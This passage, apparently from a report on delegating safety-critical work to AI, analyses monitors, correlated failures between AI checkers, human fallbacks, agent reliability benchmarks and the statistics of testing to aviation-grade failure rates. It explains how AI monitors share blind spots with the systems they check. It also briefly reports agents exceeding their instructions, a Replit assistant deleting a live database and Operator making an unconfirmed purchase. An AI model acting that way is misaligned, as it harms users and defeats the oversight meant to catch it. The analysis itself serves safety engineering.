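Finally, the monitor must not have the same blind spots as the main controller. If both rely on the same meter and it is stuck at yesterday's safe value, both will classify an overloaded line as safe. Adding more monitors does not help if they use that meter too. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short general proof that if a safe situation and a dangerous one leave exactly the same record, any monitor that reads only that record must give the same verdict on both. Distinguishing them requires information from another source, such as a second meter.

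Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor on a network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Their rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or a blocked view, the network failed this requirement 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In the two failures it missed, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover. Yang and Wang propose a further rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue, but a monitor in a real car could apply it only if it had its own way of recognising pedestrians.

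### When safeguards fail together

Suppose the AI grid controller makes 10⁻³ dangerous errors per hour, the monitor misses one in a thousand of them, and the fallback fails one time in a thousand. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, so three fairly ordinary parts seem to reach aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

For the Simplex architecture, this calculation is wrong. The fallback acts only when the monitor calls it, so it takes just one of the two to fail:

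10⁻³ × (10⁻³ + 10⁻³) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

Multiplying all three is correct if the second safeguard acts by itself. For example, a protective relay could measure the current in a line and disconnect the line without waiting for the monitor. An accident then requires both safeguards to fail, and if they fail independently, the rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Common-cause failures are what usually spoil such calculations. Suppose that one dangerous error in a hundred happens in circumstances that also defeat both safeguards, such as an ice storm that distorts every current reading. The rate is then

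10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

| Arrangement | Accidents per hour | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| AI controller alone | 10⁻³ | 6 weeks |
| Monitor that calls a fallback, independent failures | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 57 years |
| Two safeguards that act separately, independent failures | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years |
| The same two safeguards, but one error in 100 defeats both | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |

Making each safeguard ten times better would barely change the last row, because almost all the remaining accidents come from the shared cause. To reach 2 × 10⁻⁹, engineers would have to ensure that no more than one dangerous error in a million defeats both safeguards. Showing this by experiment would take about three million dangerous errors without a joint failure, or three billion hours of operation at the assumed error rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification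 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that when the target is this strict, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

According to *GURU* (2026), the main common-cause concern in the digital control systems of nuclear plants is a software fault present in every copy of a program, and the established defence is to use different designs. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested that defence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification and without communicating, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Individually the programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially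 more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entrance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that would cover them.

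Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting could not remove the geometrical mistake when two of the three programs shared it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When the same model had written all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain possible with independent failures.

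Many developers now use one AI model to check another, which raises the same problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models whether statements were true. If two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 if the errors are independent), then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

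With error rates of 10% and 5%, two independent models would both accept 0.5% of the false statements. They would both accept 2.1% if their errors had a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found across the 15 models they tested. The increase is proportionally much larger for more reliable models. Two models that each err once in a thousand cases would err together once in a million if they were independent, but once in 4,000 at a correlation of 0.25. The second model would then miss about a quarter of the first one's errors, however rare those errors were.

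Nobody has measured whether the correlation stays that high when errors are so rare, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. Choosing models from different developers isn't enough to prevent shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation dropped somewhat, but the share of false statements that both models accepted hardly changed.

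Larger groups of models have the same weakness. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 models were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%). That is about twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, although 17 problems is a small number to rely on. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

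These were mostly hard questions, and recognising a dangerous command may be easier than answering them, so the results do not measure the share of errors that a real monitor would miss. But when one language model checks another using the same information, it looks optimistic to assume that the checker would miss only one error in a hundred.

### People as the fallback

People are an attractive safeguard partly because they make more varied mistakes than AI models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. A dispatcher can also look out of the window or phone a substation to get information that the AI system lacks.

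But people need time to react. Pai's taxiing aircraft moves at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to work within 85 metres of the sign. The design allows the pilot three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking takes another 20 metres. That leaves the network about 1.2 seconds to recognise the sign. Three seconds may suit a pilot who is already steering the aircraft, but a dispatcher who has to work out what an AI system has been doing for the past hour will need much longer.

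The way a machine hands over control can make this worse. Rushby observes in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that when flying becomes difficult, cockpit automation hands the problem to the pilot without warning. Human pilots announce and confirm a handover. Rushby argues that automation should do at least that, and should then continue to handle the difficulty itself.

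People who supervise a machine that is usually right also tend to trust it too much or ignore it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) add in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a person with a mistaken picture of the situation may not respond to correct information. In 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737 over England, and smoke entered the cabin. On the older 737s that the pilots knew, cabin air came from the right engine, so they shut that one down. Several instruments correctly showed that the problem was in the left engine, but the pilots did not change their minds. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died in the crash near Kegworth. To prevent such a mistake, an AI system would have to work out what the pilots believed and why, as well as display the right reading.

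People also lack practice, because the machine takes over the routine work and leaves them only the hardest cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. If a controller makes dangerous errors at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, a dispatcher who works 1,700 hours a year would see one or two a year. If engineers improved the controller to 10⁻⁵ per hour, the dispatcher would see one in about 60 years. Simulator training can replace some of the lost experience, but only for situations that the trainers have thought of.

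Even without time pressure, adding a person does not reliably improve on the AI system. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI system, but it tended to do worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. These experiments did not test emergency takeovers, but they are a reason not to credit a human reviewer with a fixed reduction in errors. An organisation has to measure the reduction for its own staff and task.

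### Trusting the AI system as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from problems like these that a safety argument should rely on the AI system as little as possible. They argue that strong confidence in a critical component requires a thorough understanding of how it works, which nobody has for a large neural network. They would therefore surround the AI system with simpler safeguards, at least one of which engineers can build and verify by conventional methods.

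Conventional safeguards work well for a drone that must stay inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can determine the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Neither uses machine learning, so the guarantee that the drone stays inside the block doesn't depend on how the AI system flies it.

A self-driving car is harder to guard, because the safeguard has to locate other road users, and recognising them usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path. A checking program that relied on the software's output would have had the same problem.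 Simple emergency braking avoids some of this problem but covers fewer dangers. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did not prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose arranging safeguards in layers, as nuclear plants do. A plant's control system runs the reactor efficiently, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. Only the shutdown system needs very strong evidence. The limitation system makes shutdowns rarer, which matters because they are expensive and disruptive. In a car, a second AI system with its own sensors could act as the limitation system, slowing down early so that the emergency brake rarely has to act. Nobody would need to show that the two AI systems fail independently, because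 the safety claim would rest on the brake. That claim would cover only the dangers that braking can prevent.

The approach requires a safe action that a simple program can choose. Some tasks have no obvious safe action, but their results can still be checked. If an AI system proposes a plan for restoring power after a blackout, engineers can run the plan through a conventional simulator and reject it if any line overloads. This check doesn't depend on how the AI system produced the plan. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that checking results fails where no reliable method of analysis exists, such as for strategies in real-world situations. The only automated check they see there is another AI system, which would share errors with the first.

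Medical diagnosis can also lack a safe fallback. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop, but a patient with chest pain may die whether doctors operate or send the patient home. An AI system that declines to answer only passes the question to a doctor, who may be wrong too. Bloomfield and Rushby think that some applications of this kind need only modest reliability, which testing might support. But if a government asks an AI system how to respond to a military threat, it can't try out the advice first, and waiting may be the most dangerous choice. For such a task, safeguards can do little to meet the reliability target, so meeting it depends mostly on the AI system and the people who judge its advice.

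## How often do today's AI systems fail at delegated tasks?

The more often an AI system fails, the more the safeguards around it have to do. Researchers have published many success rates for AI systems, but few figures that an engineer could compare with a failure limit such as 10⁻⁹ per hour. They usually test a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and report the share of tasks it completes in a single attempt. That share does not measure how consistently the system succeeds at the same task, or how much harm its failures would do.

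### Repeating the same task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

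Every agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, made the agent's tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result, and used a language model to search the records for broken rules. They then calculated twelve scores in four groups: consistency (whether the agent does the same thing each time), robustness (whether it copes with changed conditions), predictability (whether its confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad its failures are).

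These scores are not failure rates. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

Five successes in five attempts give a consistency score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, so a grid controller that always failed to reconnect a certain substation would be perfectly consistent. Its operators could predict the failure and would know not to give it that job.

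Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which is the average of the first three groups. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded.

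Newer models were more predictable in that their stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on the GAIA benchmark they got no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Selective human review depends on that ability. If an agent is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time, reviewers can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

The newest models also broke rules less often, and their most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount. The safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, so an agent that causes a disaster in one task out of 100 and otherwise keeps the rules scores 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average for this reason. The benchmarks are also far too small to measure rare disasters. Even if an agent had succeeded in all 130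 of its basic runs on τ-bench, and the runs had been independent, the result would be evidence only of a failure rate below about 2%.

In *New Paper*, team members Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting would need three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%) before how it fails stopped mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. They concede that a straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years, but, like Liang, they expect each additional nine to take as much effort as the last.

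### Time horizons

The most widely cited measure of AI agents relates success to the length of the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of the independent evaluator METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and the agent usually works several times faster. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for any length.

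In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the best horizon had been about an hour.

METR measures horizons on tasks that come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear goal that a program can check. It compares the agent with a capable newcomer rather than someone who already knows the project, who would finish sooner. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not mean that an agent can take over three days of anyone's job. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and nobody has measured one for running a power grid.

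### From a time horizon to a failure rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to turn a time horizon into a failure rate. Suppose that every minute of a task, in human time, carries the same chance of a mistake that ruins the whole task. Success then declines with length as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

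S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

The constant chance of failure per hour is called the hazard, and it equals ln 2 / T. For a horizon of 27 hours, that gives

0.693 / 27 hours ≈ 0.026 failures per hour of human task time

An agent with this hazard would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes, and 99.9% of the time on tasks of about 2.3 minutes. Its hazard is about 26 million times 10⁻⁹ per hour. Reducing it to 10⁻⁹ per hour would take just under 25 doublings of the horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about seven and a half years, or about a year for each tenfold improvement.

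This calculation illustrates how far today's agents are from the target, but it would be a poor forecast. An agent with a hazard of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have a 50% horizon of about 79,000 years of uninterrupted human work, and no one could write a task that long or time a person doing it. The pace of doubling may also change. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the same 25 doublings would take more than 12 years.

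The two figures also differ in severity, since a failed programming task usually wastes some time, whereas aviation's limit is for failures that kill people. If only one failed task in 1,000 were catastrophic, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 26,000, which would take a little over four years to close at the current pace. But the aviation limit is per hour of operation. An agent that works five times as fast as a person completes five hours' worth of human work in each hour it runs, so its hazard per operating hour is five times its hazard per hour of human work.

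Some of the uncertainty hardly matters at this scale. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is little more than one doubling, or about four months out of seven and a half years. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

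### Is the hazard constant?

It matters far more whether success approaches 100% on short tasks as quickly as the formula implies. We can check this with the 80% horizons that METR also publishes. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figure as 25 minutes.

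The mismatch was larger for a later model. The first estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, whereas a constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of 4 hours 40 minutes. These estimates are very uncertain because the benchmark contained few tasks long enough to be difficult for the model. Cotra puts its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, both models failed more often on short tasks than their 50% horizons would imply under a constant hazard.

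The table shows the longest task an agent with a 27-hour horizon could do at each success rate if its success declined with task length as it did for either of these models. METR's curve allows this calculation because its slope is adjustable.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Slope of GPT-5's curve | Slope of Opus 4.6's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours | 2 hours |
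| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 20 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

The three columns have the same measured 50% horizon but differ about 700-fold at three nines. The bottom rows are extrapolations far beyond any data, so the 23 minutes and 2.3 minutes deserve little trust. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If one task in 100 has a faulty answer key, even an agent that never makes a mistake will score about 99%, and nobody could distinguish its score from that of an agent with two nines. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, but they start much lower and so have much further to go.

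Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from the formula. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian estimated how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, shortening a task from 23 minutes to 2.3 removes nine failures in ten. On Fithian's curve, it would remove far fewer, so dividing a dangerous job into short pieces may not make an agent much more reliable.

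Failure rates also vary among tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate of 50% is therefore a poor guide to any particular task. A grid operator who wanted to delegate one kind of switching plan would have to test the system on that kind of plan, because it could fall into any of the three groups.

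### Measurements from real work

Benchmarks mostly use tasks that a program can grade, and these tend to be tidier than ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from its own research staff's use of agents. According to Udinmwen's report on those figures, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They handled 79% of the checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in the software that runs finished models.

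Checking a training run is similar to monitoring a power plant, since both involve following a process and noticing when it goes wrong. A 21% failure rate is about twenty times the limit at the first stage of the Delegation Risk ladder, where a person still checks everything. However, these were failures to complete a job, and most presumably did no lasting harm.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such company data with horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark. Naam estimated that the extrapolated 80% horizon for the best models of September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the figure from Google's. Those ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI ability, and it is close to the 27 hours that Kinniment and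 colleagues measured at 50%, so the ratios may reflect the extrapolation as much as METR's tests.

If OpenAI's agents had a constant hazard and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, they would complete at most 11% of tasks that take a person two hours or more, but they completed 46% of the research tasks. Assuming the horizon and the completion rate describe similar work, the agents fail surprisingly often at short tasks, and their success rate falls relatively slowly as tasks get longer. Many failures must then have causes present from the start, such as an unclear request or missing background. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses.

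The newest models still do worse at ordinary work than their benchmark scores suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Reports of harm from deployed agents are harder to turn into rates. Rabanser and colleagues note that a programming assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. To estimate how often such failures happen, we would need to know how many times similar agents had the same opportunity and did no damage.

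### Narrow systems and general agents

Failure rates with a clear denominator are easier to find for systems that do one job under fixed conditions. In driving, companies count crashes per mile. One of the clearest examples outside driving comes from medicine. In 2018 US regulators authorised a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides whether to refer patients to a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images. Abràmoff and colleagues analysed results from 819 patients in ordinary clinics in the trial that supported the decision. The program missed about 13% of patients who had the disease and wrongly referred about 10% of those who did not.

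A miss rate of 13% is more than ten thousand times what Gooen's medical-device grade allows. It can be acceptable because the disease usually develops slowly, a later screening may catch what the first one missed, and many patients would otherwise not be examined. The figure is also specific to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, photographed with one type of camera. General-purpose models are not limited to a defined use in this way, and GPT-5.4's error rate of 27% in Chatrath and colleagues' audits does not apply to other tasks it might do in a hospital.

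Conditions assumed to be fixed can also change without warning. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) cites the episode, in which the company's remote staff seem to have been overwhelmed by simultaneous requests for help. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car, but the power cut was a common-cause failure, in which many cars and their human backup failed together.

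In a report for the New Lines Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, Carchidi argues that current machine learning is unfit for safety-critical work without human supervision. The argument rests on three observations: higher benchmark scores do not guarantee performance, scores change when testers vary the questions, and success on a benchmark does not reliably carry over to the real world. Carchidi also quotes the National Academies' judgment that the gap between 95% and ten nines is "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

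The main example is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a program must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard problems, up from about 35% for GPT-4. It solved 37.3% on a version with altered and randomised wording, and 23.6% of problems that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that follows explicit rules, solved every problem in every version and was much faster.

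These results are out of date as evidence of what AI can do. The best 50% horizon that METR had measured in January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the best public models reached more than five times that in November, although on a different set of tasks. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, the newest models also predicted their own success more accurately and broke fewer rules. Carchidi's point about guarantees is less dated, because consistency improved little in the same tests and OpenAI's agents still failed about one training-run check in five.

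Carchidi wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules, for use where failures are dangerous. The comparison with Fast Downward shows what such systems might achieve. The planner can guarantee its answers because it works from a complete, formal description of the blocks and the permitted moves, which a person normally has to write. A general agent could write that description from an ordinary request and pass it to the planner. The plan would then be correct for the problem as described, but it could still fail if the agent had left a block out of the description.

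## Can testing show a failure rate as low as aviation's?

Few delegated tasks have a complete formal description that a planner could work from, so the usual way to learn how often an AI system fails is to run it and count the failures. This works well when failures are fairly common. Testing against a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take longer than anyone can wait, and most of the methods researchers have found to shorten the test don't shorten it nearly enough.

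### How long a clean test has to last

Suppose a grid controller makes dangerous errors independently of one another and at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without one is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−rT)

Testers want a record that a worse controller would be unlikely to produce. For 95% confidence, a controller that only just exceeds the limit should have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives

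T = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on ten thousand. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

For a system that performs separate tasks, the same reasoning uses the chance p of failing at each task. The number of clean trials needed for confidence C is

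n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Testers need about 4,600 trials without a failure to show 99.9% reliability with 99% confidence. The last column of the table applies the 95% figures to a controller that issues one command a minute.

| Limit, failures per trial | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | Time at one trial a minute (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 5 hours |
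| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 6 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 5,700 years |

So testing can support the less strict targets in Section 2 fairly easily. The 95% confidence figure means that a controller which missed the limit would have passed the test at most one time in twenty, not that the controller has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. How reassuring a pass is depends on how likely the controller was to miss the limit in the first place.

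### Two arguments from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 examined possible ways around this arithmetic. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA started with the obvious one, testing many copies at once. If the required failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a test of 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure at that rate. They noted that fault-tolerant flight equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

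Another way is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, and on the fitted trend each repair cut it about fourfold. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the same trend, the programmers would have to find and remove 23 faults to reach that level. Finding the last of these would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing, and even the program that needed the least testing would have taken 45,000 years.

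Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones cause failures less and less often, and removing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. The owner of a single machine can ignore such a fault, but across a million copies running at once, it would cause an error about every two days.

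Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that acts rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a program makes one decision a day and each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, the average wait for a failure at their very strict limit drops to 1.3 years. The grid's emergency function might qualify, because it is usually idle and engineers can simulate thousands of collapses in a day. They would have to check whether each response was right, though, which often takes longer than producing it. Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that this shifted the doubt to the simulator and to the program that judges the results. For example, three billion simulated hours provide no evidence about iced current meters if the simulator never models that icing.

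Littlewood and Strigini's main argument in 1993 was Bayesian, which means that it starts from an observer's beliefs before the test and works out how the results should change them. They described the initial belief about the failure rate by a standard curve with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t clean hours is

P(t more clean hours) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

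For an observer who knows nothing about the system beforehand, a = 1 and b = 0, so the probability of t more clean hours after t₀ clean hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A clean record of 1,000 hours then gives an even chance of another 1,000 clean hours, a 10% chance of another 9,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of another billion. This observer would need a record of a billion clean hours to have an even chance of another billion.

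A stronger initial belief in the system's reliability would help, but it needs evidence, which could come from the record of the development method. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Success here means meeting the strict target, which hardly anyone has been able to confirm for even one earlier system.

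Neither paper denies that extremely reliable software can exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches that were reportedly out of service for no more than three minutes a year. They claim that nobody could have known the switches were this reliable until they had been in use for a long time. They also set no numerical limit on the reliability that testing can support. In 2011 they objected to readers who attributed to them a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can do.

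### Shortening the test with prior knowledge

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, the formula for trials without failures requires 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than showing that it is below a limit, would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving, before release, that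 their cars cause few enough deaths.

Their calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, tried to use the other information. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires the assessor to state how likely every possible failure rate is, and when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of those probabilities that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor might be 90% confident that a car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, without specifying how the remaining 10% is spread. The method then uses whichever distribution fits this belief and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

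For a clean record, the worst case is easy to describe. Call the ambitious goal g, the limit to be shown p, and the initial confidence that the car meets the goal θ. The least favourable distribution puts all of θ exactly at g, so that a good car is no better than promised. It puts the rest just above p, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Working out the confidence C after n clean miles and solving for n gives, very nearly,

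n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − g)

An assessor who wants 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than human drivers', and who starts out 90% confident that the rate is at least a hundred times lower than that, needs 69 million miles of driving without a death. This is a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

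The formula also shows how much the initial belief contributes. An assessor who was already 95% confident would need no miles. No clean record, however long, can support a claim stricter than g, because the assessor began with no opinion about anything below it. The advantage over the RAND method disappears once deaths occur. To show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' assessor would need 79 billion miles, while the RAND method requires 5 billion.

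The method reduces the testing needed for aviation's limit by a similar proportion. An assessor who was 90% confident that a system fails less than once in 10¹¹ hours would need about 750 million failure-free hours, instead of three billion, to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. That would still take one machine 86,000 years. The assessor would also have to justify the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify, together with the past record of similar subsystems.

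### What Waymo's record establishes

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their RAND report, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that the report had called impossible to cover before release. Waymo covered that distance by carrying passengers, so the evidence came too late to inform the decision to release the cars.

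| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

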